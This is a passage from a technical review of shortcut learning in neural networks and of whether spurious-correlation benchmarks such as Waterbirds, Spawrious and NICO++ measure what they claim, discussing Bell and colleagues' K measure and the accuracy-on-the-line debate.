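Networks can rely too heavily on a less reliable feature because it is easier to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call a feature's ease of learning its availability and its reliability its predictivity. In their artificial data, the core feature gave the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut feature 85%. When they multiplied the shortcut's size by 64, networks relied on it more than the statistically optimal classifier does. They compared against an optimal classifier because both features carry information, so some use of the weaker one may be justified. Linear models showed little of this bias, and deeper networks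 showed more than shallow ones.

The same team found a similar effect in pictures of a circle and a square, where a standard image network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable guide. When they shrank the background in Waterbirds images or removed its colour, accuracy rose on birds in the wrong surroundings. This is fairly direct evidence that networks use backgrounds as shortcuts partly because backgrounds fill so much of the picture.

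A third setting is the number of exceptions to the shortcut. Their percentage alone is a poor guide to how hard a planted test is. If 1% of a thousand examples are exceptions, for instance, a network can memorise all ten. Qiu and colleagues found that networks given an endless supply of fresh examples eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when only 1% of examples were exceptions. With a limited dataset, the delay in learning the core feature led to worse performance.

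The training algorithm also affects which feature a model relies on. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for a simplified case that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training algorithm, favors a simple spurious feature over a core feature that depends on whether two inputs differ. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that, on Qiu and colleagues' product-style data, replacing SGD with Adam, another common algorithm, reduced reliance on the spurious feature and raised test accuracy. Comparing a fix with ERM can therefore be misleading if the two use different algorithms.

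### Spawrious

In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) call Coloured MNIST over-simplistic and offer a planted test with more realistic images. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of surroundings. They then captioned each picture with a second model and discarded those whose caption did not mention a dog.

The dataset has two designs. In the one-to-one design, each breed has its own background in 97% of its pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other, and the remaining pictures of all breeds share one background. In the easy version, most training bulldogs stand in the desert and the rest on a beach, while all test bulldogs stand on dirt, which was the labradors' background in training. In the many-to-many design, each pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds, without exception in training,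 and the test swaps the background pairs. The background therefore narrows the choice to two breeds in training. A network that relied on this and then looked at the dog to choose between the two would be wrong on every test picture.

ERM with a ResNet-50 scored 71.3% on the hard one-to-one set and 58.7% on the hard many-to-many set, although every method reached 98–99% on new pictures like the training ones. The errors suggest that the network relied partly on the background. On the hard one-to-one set, the most common mistake was to call a dachshund a labrador, and the test dachshunds appeared in snow, as the labradors had in training. But 58.7% is well above the 25% expected from random guessing, so the network still used the dogs' appearance to some extent.

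Lynch and colleagues based the labels "easy", "medium" and "hard" on how well ERM did, and they give no theoretical reason for the differences. The order of difficulty can change with the network. With the larger ResNet-50, ERM did worse on the medium many-to-many set (53.1%) than on the hard one. The ranking of fixes also changed. MMD-AAE, which makes the network's features look alike across environments, had the best average of six methods with the smaller ResNet-18 but nearly tied with ERM for last with ResNet-50. These are average accuracies, the usual measure for Spawrious. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) also reports worst-group accuracy for its own method but found no earlier worst-group results to compare it with.

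### Known backgrounds and new ones

In the medium one-to-one set of Spawrious, the test images show three breeds on backgrounds that were paired with other breeds in training. Corgis appear on snow, which is absent from that set's training images. A model can therefore misclassify a corgi because the background is unfamiliar, or a bulldog because it learned to associate the background with another breed. Overall accuracy does not distinguish between these two errors.

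In a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) put black silhouettes of MNIST digits on small photographs. Each digit had its own set of N photographs, so in training the photograph always revealed the digit. One of the thesis's two tests reuses the training photographs but shuffles which set goes with which digit. The other uses photographs the network has never seen.

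Hidayat used these tests to study ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. The table shows accuracy for a small network when each digit had four photographs.

| Test | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled known photographs | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| New photographs | 45.7% | 67.6% |

The ensemble gains 22 points on the second test but less than 5 on the first. Someone who ran only the second test might conclude that the ensemble had largely overcome the shortcut. However, the new photographs in that test remove the misleading cue and also introduce unfamiliar scenery, so a gain could come from relying less on the background or from coping better with novelty. The shuffling in the first test changes only the link between photograph and digit.

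He also measured how often the network's answer matched the digit the photograph had originally been paired with. With eight photographs per digit, the ensemble cut this rate from 26.9% to 16.3% and raised accuracy on shuffled photographs from 71.3% to 88.4%. The ensemble's two figures add up to more than 100%, which is possible only if the shuffle left some digits with their own photographs. Even a network that ignored backgrounds would therefore have a rate above zero, so 16.3% probably overstates the ensemble's reliance on them. It is also unclear from this measure whether each network relied less on the background or the networks' errors cancelled out.

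The results depend heavily on the loss function and the size of the network. With eight photographs per digit, the small network did 33 points worse when Hidayat replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the more common loss for classifiers. Two larger networks scored only 13.0% and 26.6% on the shuffled photographs, perhaps because they could memorise more of them. These numbers may not hold for ensembles in general.

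### Spanish code and English prose

A 2026 study applied the same idea to language models. The researchers fine-tuned a language model, meaning they continued training an existing one, to separate computer code from prose. In the training data, all the code came with Spanish text and all the prose was in English. When they tested the model on Spanish prose and code with English text, it sorted the passages by language.

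They repeated this with 37 binary features, including lying, a confident tone, capital letters and a planted random string. Of the possible pairs of features, 663 were usable. For each pair, they trained on two opposite combinations of values and tested on the other two, then swapped the training and test combinations, for a total of 1,326 contests. Most of the tests used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. A second language model wrote most of the passages, and a third checked that each had the intended features.

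The measure is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to the label favoured by feature A over the label favoured by feature B, averaged over the two test combinations. A value of 0 means that neither feature dominates, and a value of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1 in favour of A. The researchers then looked for a single number s for each feature such that

average log-odds for A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

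They call s the feature's strength. As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' strengths predicts which one wins. When they left out one pair and predicted its winner from the rest, they were right in 92.4% of cases, and in 96.5% for probes on the model's activations. Language and "leetspeak" (writing 3 for e, for example) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest.

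In one example, the model had learned from emotional passages that were false and flat passages that were true. It was then tested on an emotional passage that was true and a flat one in which every sentence was blatantly false, and it classified both by tone. A lie detector trained on examples that also differ in style could easily learn to detect the style instead.

However, a feature's relative strength can depend on how it is measured and how the features are paired. Rankings from fine-tuning and from probes agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.63). A model trained to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but when the researchers paired confidence with sadness, it learned confidence. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every input the same label.

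The researchers also tried to make models rely on the weaker feature. Adding exceptions helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the data, which fits the reasoning about memorisation above. When the researchers added all of one missing combination, labelled by the weaker feature, the model handled the last combination correctly in 69% of pairs. It failed systematically when the gap in strength was above about 12.7. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned model towards that feature but hardly affected a probe.

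AI agents carried out much of this work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher who wrote it up thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. Earlier work on images supports the main finding, that models reliably use some features over others when both fit the data.

### When the training data contain no exceptions

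Much of that earlier support comes from *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021). The researchers made training sets of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each identified the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on every combination of these features and scored the same answers once for each feature, treating that feature as the correct label. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends the same procedure for finding out which cue a model uses. In the 2021 study, three quite different kinds of network all relied on colour far more than on the other features. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied most on size. On photographs of faces, they tended to use ethnicity ahead of gender and age.

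None of these networks made a mistake in the ordinary sense, because several rules fit the training data equally well, as in the task with stars and moons. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between those rules. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, and it identifies shortcuts by comparing two features on examples where they conflict. The training data contain no such examples when the correlation is perfect.

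A method that uses only the labelled training data may learn to classify by shape, as the experimenter wanted, because it favours complicated features over simple ones. If the experimenter wanted colour instead, the method would still learn shape from the same data, and the result would count as a failure. A preference for complicated features could be useful in applications where shortcuts tend to be simpler than core features, but the test cannot confirm that this is true of any particular application.

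The alternative is to use information from outside the labelled training set. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of training pictures in which cows always stand on grass and camels always stand on sand. They train one network with two outputs, each of which must fit the training labels. They also require the outputs to be statistically independent on unlabelled pictures from the setting where the classifier will be used. They require independence rather than disagreement because an output that always gave the opposite answer would still depend on the same feature. If this works, one output learns to recognise the animal and the other the background. A person then labels a few pictures on which the outputs disagree, such as a cow in the desert, and keeps the output that is right.

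The method needs few labels. In the tests with a complete correlation, Lee and colleagues did better with 4 labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. But the unlabelled pictures must include some in which the spurious and intended features don't occur together, and someone who knows the right answer must still supply the labels. The method uses this information well, although it did not identify the intended feature from the original data alone.

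A network also doesn't always learn a shortcut when the planted feature predicts the label perfectly. In Hidayat's data the photograph always revealed the digit, but with 32 or more photographs per digit, the small network still scored above 91% on images with shuffled photographs. Memorizing at least 320 photographs was presumably harder for the network than learning the shapes of ten digits.

### How far planted features resemble real ones

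Planted features are useful because the experimenter knows the right answer and the score it would get. With real data, a low score might mean that the model relies on a shortcut, that the labels are poor or that the task is hard. The greyscale control in Coloured MNIST rules out poor labels and task difficulty as explanations. Planting a feature also lets researchers change one thing at a time, which is how they learned that a model can rely on the less reliable of two features if it is easier to learn.

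The main objection is that the planted feature may be much easier to learn than a real one. Qiu and colleagues complain that the spurious features in Waterbirds, Coloured MNIST and similar datasets were chosen ad hoc, which makes their complexity hard to justify. The planted feature may also be too strongly correlated with the label. In one Spawrious environment, background and breed agree in 97% of pictures. The correlation was weaker in the X-ray data of Zech and colleagues, where about two-thirds of the scans from the hospital with the most pneumonia showed no pneumonia.

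A planted feature can also be easier to separate from the core feature than a real one. A colour can change without affecting the digit, whereas disease and treatment are often hard to tell apart in a medical image. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the core and spurious features ended up in two distinct groups of neurons, and retraining the last layer helped mainly by reducing the weights on the spurious group. If a real network mixed the two features in the same neurons, retraining the last layer would probably help less. The choice of planted feature can also put a method at a disadvantage. The same researchers built a task in which the network learns both features at the same time, and showed that methods that rely on the network learning the spurious feature first, such as Just Train Twice, can fail completely.

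An experimenter who plants a spurious feature may not know what other shortcuts the data contain. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes a network trained from scratch on Waterbirds that first learned to call every bird a landbird, because most of them are. A test for reliance on the background would have missed this shortcut. In experiments by Scimeca and colleagues on face photographs, ethnicity, gender and age together could not explain the networks' perfect scores on faces like those in the training set, which suggests that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled.

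Some findings from simple data, such as the effect of a background's size, also hold in more realistic images. Qiu and colleagues also saw similar learning curves in their strings of numbers, in Waterbirds and in Coloured MNIST. But researchers planted the spurious feature in all three datasets, so the similarity is weak evidence about shortcuts that arise by accident.

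## Whether a benchmark measures the failure it names

Researchers usually judge a fix by its worst-group accuracy on a few standard benchmarks, such as Waterbirds and CelebA. If these benchmarks all measure reliance on spurious correlations, they should rank the fixes in much the same order. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that they often rank them differently. It calculated how well each pair of benchmarks agreed, using the scores of 22 methods from SubpopBench, a large comparison published in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

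Methods' scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and their scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. NICO++ is a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings such as grass, rock and water. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) came first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++. Average worst-group accuracy was 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, with standard deviations across methods of 6.2 and 5.8 points. The two benchmarks therefore did not disagree because every method was close to the maximum score on one of them, which would have left only noise to rank.

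The DFR example is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from runs in which every method had group labels and the researchers chose settings by test accuracy (oracle selection). When Yang and colleagues withheld the group labels, DFR came first on both benchmarks. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves and chose settings on validation data, LISA, which trains on blends of images, did best on Waterbirds. NICO++ scores are also noisy because the dataset has 360 groups with at most 50 test images each, so one image changes a group's accuracy by at least two percentage points. The correlations are better evidence that benchmarks disagree than the rank of any one method is, but chance may account for part of them.

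### Three requirements

No one knows exactly how much a network relies on an image's background, so there is no true ranking of fixes to check a benchmark against. Psychologists who measure anxiety have the same problem, but they can check whether a new questionnaire agrees with existing ones. This agreement is called convergent validity. It is harder to say which spurious-correlation benchmarks should agree, partly because, as Bell and Wang found, papers use "spurious" in several senses. Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark.

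1. Ordinary training must fail. A network trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
2. Methods must get different scores. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. Similar benchmarks must agree. Two benchmarks that are difficult for the same reason should rank methods alike, and agreement should weaken as the benchmarks become less similar.

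Other researchers have made complaints that fit the first two requirements. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular tests of natural shift contain no harmful change in a spurious correlation. Lynch and colleagues, in a later version of their paper on Spawrious, describe some older benchmarks as over-saturated. The third requirement is the most original, and it needs a measure of how similar two benchmarks are.

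### Why mutual information is not enough

A common measure of a spurious correlation is the mutual information between the label Y and the spurious feature A (the "attribute"):

I(Y; A) = Σ P(y, a) × log [ P(y, a) / (P(y) × P(a)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of label and attribute. It is zero if knowing the attribute doesn't help predict the label, and it grows as each becomes easier to predict from the other. For the four group sizes in Waterbirds, it is 0.37.

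The mutual information between label and attribute depends only on how often they occur together. Bell and colleagues argue that it also matters how easily the network can detect the attribute and how hard the intended task is. Replacing the backgrounds in Waterbirds with noise would leave the mutual information unchanged, but the network would have no shortcut to learn. Replacing the birds with noise instead would also leave it unchanged, but the network would have little except the background to learn from.

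The Animals vs. Plants (AvP) dataset contains real photographs from Asia and Europe, and its four groups are exactly as large as those in Waterbirds. The continent therefore predicts the class as well as the background predicts the bird in Waterbirds, and the mutual information is 0.37 in both datasets. But a simple classifier that used a pretrained network's features could not identify the continent better than chance, so the correlation is of little use as a shortcut. Yang and colleagues, who graded their datasets by mutual information, had noted that it doesn't measure how easy an attribute is to detect, but they expected most attributes to be easy.

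### The measure K

Bell and colleagues instead compare a network that is free to use the spurious correlation with one that pays a penalty for using it.

1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Train the same kind of network again, but multiply the loss on each example by N/n_g, where N is the size of the training set and n_g is the size of the example's group. On Waterbirds, this weight is about 86 for a waterbird on land and 1.4 for a landbird on land. All groups then count equally, so the background no longer predicts the label.
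3. Take the test images from the worst group, and calculate the probability that each network assigns to their correct labels.
4. Divide the reweighted network's probability by the ERM network's, and take the logarithm.

In symbols, with Y and X standing for the labels and images of the worst test group:

K = log [ P(Y | X, reweighted model) / P(Y | X, ERM model) ]

The probability of all the labels together is the product of the probabilities for single images, so the logarithm turns K into a sum:

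K = Σ [ log p_reweighted(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log p_ERM(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Cross-entropy loss is −log p, so K is the ERM network's loss on the worst group minus the reweighted network's loss on it. It measures how much reweighting helps the worst group. The sum as written would grow with the number of test images, but the published values are small enough that they are presumably averages per image. If they are, and if the logarithms are natural, the K of 1.32 for Waterbirds means that reweighting makes the correct label about 3.7 times as probable on a typical image from the worst group.

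K can rise without any gain in accuracy. If there are two classes and reweighting raises the probability of an image's correct label from 1% to 40%, that image adds 3.7 to the sum, but the networks trained with and without reweighting both misclassify it.

Bell and colleagues checked K on altered copies of familiar datasets. When they strengthened the correlation between label and attribute in Waterbirds and CelebA, K rose, as it should. Adding noise to the backgrounds of Waterbirds lowered K, and adding it over the birds raised K. Because networks can memorise noise, the researchers also tried plain grey backgrounds, which lowered K too. Background noise did not lower K when bird and background were uncorrelated from the start. They also made Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and its K was 1.32, the same as for Waterbirds. These checks are good evidence that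 K responds to all three influences, at least when a planted background is the main source of difficulty.

### Which benchmarks pass

The table gives the results for ten benchmarks. The last column shows how much a benchmark's correlation with other benchmarks falls per unit of difference in K. A valid benchmark should have a clearly positive number there.

| Benchmark | Task and supposed spurious feature | K | Spread across groups, ERM | Spread across methods | Fall in agreement |
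|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour; gender | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays; race and gender | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird; background | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | Type of bird; background | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments; groups mentioned | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST | Digit; colour | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
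| AvP | Animal or plant; continent | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog; indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | Nine kinds of object; background | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences; negation | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, while MultiNLI and AvP fail only the third. AvP was meant to have no useful shortcut, so its failure is reassuring. The paper sets no numerical threshold, though, and the gap between passing and failing can be small. AvP and MetaShift pass the second requirement with a spread of 3.0 points, while ImageNetBG fails it with 2.2.

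The verdict on ImageNetBG may depend more on its missing background annotations than on its images. Without those annotations, the SubpopBench version uses the nine classes as its groups. Networks train on ordinary photographs and are tested on objects with swapped backgrounds. A network that relied on backgrounds could lose accuracy about equally on all nine classes, and the test for ERM failure would not detect the loss because no class would stand out as the worst.

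The case against MultiNLI has a different weakness. Bell and colleagues used different kinds of network for images and text, and they say that K cannot be compared between the two. But MultiNLI and CivilComments are the only text benchmarks in the study, so to see how MultiNLI's agreement with other benchmarks changes with K, they must have compared it with image benchmarks. There are other reasons to doubt that MultiNLI is a good test. Its K is slightly negative, and Yang and colleagues classify its main problem as a shortage of sentences with negation, not a spurious correlation. Bell and colleagues say they object to using MultiNLI for a purpose its makers did not intend, not to the dataset itself.

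NICO++ has the lowest K, at −0.47, but counts as valid. Its ERM accuracy varies by 11.1 points across groups, and it agrees least with the benchmarks whose K is furthest from its own. The requirements don't include a positive K, so a dataset can pass as a valid benchmark for spurious correlations even though penalising the spurious correlation makes the worst group's results worse. Some groups in NICO++ have no training images, and reweighting can't make up for that. Yang and colleagues list the dataset's problems as missing groups and uneven group and class sizes, not spurious correlation. Results on Waterbirds and NICO++ may conflict because the two benchmarks measure different abilities, since a method can be good at weakening a shortcut but poor at recognising objects in settings it has never seen.

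### Choosing a method for a new dataset

If benchmarks rank methods differently, a user needs to know which methods do well on most of them. Bell and colleagues looked at each method's median worst-group accuracy and how much it varied between benchmarks. Four of the 22 methods had a high median and low variation: Group DRO, ReWeight, ReSample and CRT. ReWeight and ReSample are forms of the balancing described earlier, and CRT retrains the last layer on balanced data. The four methods' scores still depended heavily on a benchmark's K, so a high median doesn't guarantee good accuracy on a particular dataset.

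The researchers therefore suggest calculating K for the new dataset and using the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tested this advice by treating each dataset in turn as the new one, and also included Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, grouped by geographic region. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of three choices: the method with the best average over all benchmarks (Group DRO), the method with the best average over valid benchmarks (ReSample), and the method that did best on the closest benchmark.

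| New dataset | Group DRO | ReSample | Winner on closest benchmark | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 | CheXpert |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 | Citybirds |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 | Waterbirds |
| Coloured MNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 | Waterbirds |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 | Coloured MNIST |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 | MetaShift |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 | Citybirds |
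| Dollar Street | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 | NICO++ |

Bell and colleagues count this as a success on five of the eight datasets, but on NICO++ the advice only ties, because it also leads to ReSample. On CelebA, Coloured MNIST and Dollar Street, it beats the better of the two alternatives by less than half a point. Each score averages only three training runs, so differences that small could easily be due to chance. The one larger gain, 1.1 points on Waterbirds, comes from using the method that did best on Citybirds. Citybirds is Waterbirds with different backgrounds, and a user with a new problem will rarely have a benchmark that similar to it.

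But the largest difference in the table is on MetaShift, where following the advice gives a result 7.7 points lower than using ReSample. The closest benchmark was not very close to MetaShift, with a K of 0.80 against 0.18, and its coloured digits have little in common with MetaShift's cats and dogs. Over all eight datasets, following the advice averages 71.8%, slightly worse than always using ReSample (72.3%) and slightly better than always using Group DRO (71.5%).

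This test is small, and without MetaShift the result would favour the advice by about half a point. Leaving out invalid benchmarks before averaging has somewhat better support, since ReSample beats Group DRO on six of nine datasets and practically equals it on CivilComments. Bell and colleagues say only that choosing by the closest benchmark "may improve performance".

### What else can raise K

CheXpert has a slightly higher K than Waterbirds, but the mutual information between its labels and patients' race and gender is below 0.001, so race and gender barely help predict the label. Something else must account for most of CheXpert's K, because a network can't gain much from such a weak correlation, however easy it is to detect.

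The most likely explanation is class imbalance. About 90% of the training images belong to one class, and giving every group the same total weight also gives the two classes equal weight. Yang and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on CheXpert from 41.7% to 74.3% by resampling only the classes, without group labels. Bell and colleagues' best result with group labels was only slightly higher, at 75.1%.

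AvP has the same class imbalance as Waterbirds, roughly three to one, but its K is only 0.22, so moderate imbalance does not produce a high K by itself. However, none of the checks on K varied only the class balance. A high K therefore shows that reweighting helps the worst group, but not yet that a spurious correlation is the reason. This also affects the advice about close benchmarks, because that advice pairs CheXpert with Citybirds, where the background really is a shortcut.

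Even among datasets with a real spurious correlation, K combines three influences in one number. A strong correlation with a feature that is hard to see could give the same K as a weak correlation with an obvious one, and there is no reason to expect the same fix to work best on both. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing (2026)* makes a related argument about individual examples. It proves, in a simplified setting, that a network learns the spurious feature faster early in training, so a single difficulty score mostly reflects that feature. It therefore measures the difficulty of the core and spurious parts separately.

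### The reference model and the need for group labels

Grouping benchmarks by K is also partly circular, because reweighting is one of the fixes that researchers use these benchmarks to compare. If K measures how much reweighting helps, then the groups partly reflect how well one family of fixes works, and it would not be surprising if scores for methods in that family followed K.

Bell and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They recalculated K with Group DRO in place of reweighting, and the two versions had a correlation of 0.97 over all their benchmarks and altered datasets. Recalculating K with other learning rates and batch sizes always gave a correlation above 0.9 with the original values, though they left NICO++ and Dollar Street out of the batch-size runs because training became unstable. K is therefore not specific to one training recipe. But Group DRO also works by giving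 more weight to groups on which the model does badly, so the rerun mainly shows that two closely related methods help on the same datasets. A network trained on data without the spurious correlation would be a more independent reference, and this is possible for datasets where the correlation was planted, such as Waterbirds.

The need for group labels is harder to avoid, and Bell and colleagues list it among the limitations. Both the reweighted network and the choice of the worst group depend on these labels. When the researchers randomly flipped a growing share of the background annotations, K became steadily worse at detecting the correlation. Users who don't know what the spurious feature is, or have no labels for it, can't calculate K, and they are the ones who most need help choosing a method. Bell and colleagues also distinguish between meeting a requirement and passing their test for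 it, since a standard deviation, for example, can be large because of a single outlier.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

K seems to have had little influence on later work. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied ten datasets with a measure that again uses only the annotations. Their "bias level" is the largest value, over all labels y and attributes a, of

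P(a | y) / P(a)

In Waterbirds, 95% of waterbirds are on water, compared with 26% of all the birds, which gives a bias level of 3.67. The values for four similar datasets run in almost the opposite order to K:

| Dataset | Bias level | K |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1.62 | 2.39 |
| Waterbirds | 3.67 | 1.32 |
| MultiNLI | 2.28 | −0.15 |
| NICO | 11.06 | −0.47 |

Waterbirds and MultiNLI are the only pair that both measures rank in the same order. Part of the contrast arises because the bias level can't exceed 2 with two equally common backgrounds, but can reach 10 with ten equally common colours. The NICO dataset in this study is also a different test from NICO++, because it has only six classes and its makers selected the images to create a correlation.

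Dharmasiri and colleagues found that a lower bias level did not reliably make a network more robust. In one experiment, they kept the bias level equal by drawing small training sets with the same number of images from each group, and varied only which images they chose. On Waterbirds, training on the most difficult images from each group gave lower worst-group accuracy than training on randomly chosen ones. This supports the argument that counting labels and attributes is not enough, although it doesn't test K itself.

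Researchers still test new fixes on the familiar datasets. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification (2026)* evaluates its method on Waterbirds, CelebA, a version of Coloured MNIST and two other datasets, with worst-group accuracy as the main measure. Waterbirds and CelebA both meet the three requirements, so using them is defensible on grounds of validity. But Bell and colleagues say that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because its annotators assigned each person one of two genders by appearance, which could harm people who don't fit those categories.

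A benchmark's performance measure can also miss failures that matter to users, and worst-group accuracy misses some. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class, meaning that a larger share of their predictions of that class were wrong. In a hospital, a fix could therefore find more of the missed patients but also raise more false alarms. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) examined models that output a set of possible labels, which should contain the right one at a stated rate. With one threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's sets contained the right label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of those in the worst group. Setting a separate threshold for each group closed most of that gap without changing the model, regardless of the training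 method.

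## Natural shifts and the link between ordinary and shifted accuracy

In Waterbirds and Coloured MNIST, researchers create the shift between training and test data by changing the backgrounds or colours. Tests of natural shift use differences that already exist, for instance by training a classifier on tissue slides from some hospitals and testing it on slides from another. Any spurious features are therefore realistic, but researchers don't know which ones the data contain or whether their link to the label changes in the test data.

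Many of these tests come from two collections, WILDS and DomainBed. WILDS includes Camelyon17, which has patches of lymph-node tissue, some containing breast cancer that has spread, from five hospitals that stain and scan slides differently. It also includes iWildCam, which has pictures of animals from automatic cameras and includes new camera sites in the test, and FMoW, which has satellite images and includes later years in the test. DomainBed includes Terra Incognita, another set of wildlife pictures, and PACS, which shows seven kinds of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced DomainBed and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well on it as specialised methods.

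*OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In diversity shift, the main kind in PACS, the test data look unlike anything in training. In correlation shift, the link between a feature and the label changes, as the link between colour and label does in Coloured MNIST.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They measured each model's in-distribution accuracy ("ordinary accuracy" below) and its out-of-distribution accuracy ("shifted accuracy"), and plotted the two as one point. For most pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a straight line after a change of scale:

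Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

Here a and b are the same for every model tested on a given pair of datasets. Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the top of the scale, where a plot of the raw accuracies would have to bend because no accuracy can exceed 100%. If a is 1 and b is −1, for example, a model with 97.7% ordinary accuracy has 84% shifted accuracy, and one with 84% ordinary accuracy has 50%.

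The line often fit the results closely. On FMoW, it accounted for 98% of the variation among 162 models. On iWildCam, it accounted for 88% among networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, but only 54% among networks trained from scratch. In several of the experiments, changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data moved it only along the line.

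Camelyon17 was an exception. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy had shifted accuracies anywhere from about 50%, the level expected from random guessing, to 95%. The spread remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

### What people infer from the line

If models differ in how much they rely on a feature that helps on the training distribution but misleads on the test distribution, those that rely on it most will have the highest ordinary accuracy and the lowest shifted accuracy. A plot of shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy should then slope downwards, but on most benchmarks it slopes upwards. Many researchers have concluded from this that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, and that the way to get a robust model is to get an accurate one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*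 (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) quotes Wenzel and colleagues, who advise practitioners who want robustness to concentrate on ordinary accuracy.

Miller and colleagues were more cautious, writing that it was unclear whether raising ordinary accuracy was the only way, or even the best way, to raise shifted accuracy. They left open whether special methods could improve on ERM.

The inference also assumes that the models differ mainly in how much they use the spurious feature. If they all rely on the background equally but some are better at recognising animals, ordinary and shifted accuracy will rise together, so the line will slope upwards even though relying on the background reduces every model's shifted accuracy. That reduction would lower the whole line without changing its direction, as would a test set that was merely harder.

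### The misspecification argument

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou, Weng and Koyejo (2025) accept that the lines slope upwards but blame the test data. Their argument has five steps.

1. A test of reliance on spurious features should favour a model that uses only core features over one that also uses spurious ones.
2. It does so only if the shift does enough damage to the spurious features. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper by three of the same researchers, gives a sufficient form of this condition: the features' correlation with the label must reverse, or the signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.
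3. When the shift is that damaging, models that owe their ordinary accuracy to spurious features lose shifted accuracy, and the strong positive correlation disappears.
4. Most popular benchmarks do have a strong positive correlation.
5. So most of them don't meet the condition, and a high score on them is no evidence of robustness to spurious correlations. The researchers call such benchmarks misspecified.

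The second step is the least obvious, because one might expect any weakening of the spurious link to expose a model that uses it. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, ran a small simulation that helps here. In simplified form, the quantity to predict is

y = x + s × r + noise

where x is the core feature, r is the spurious one and s is the strength of the spurious link. In training, s is 1. Let x, r and the noise be independent, each with a variance of 1. A model that uses only x then predicts x, and one that uses both features predicts x + r. Their average squared errors on test data are s² + 1 and (s − 1)² + 1:

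| s in the test data | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
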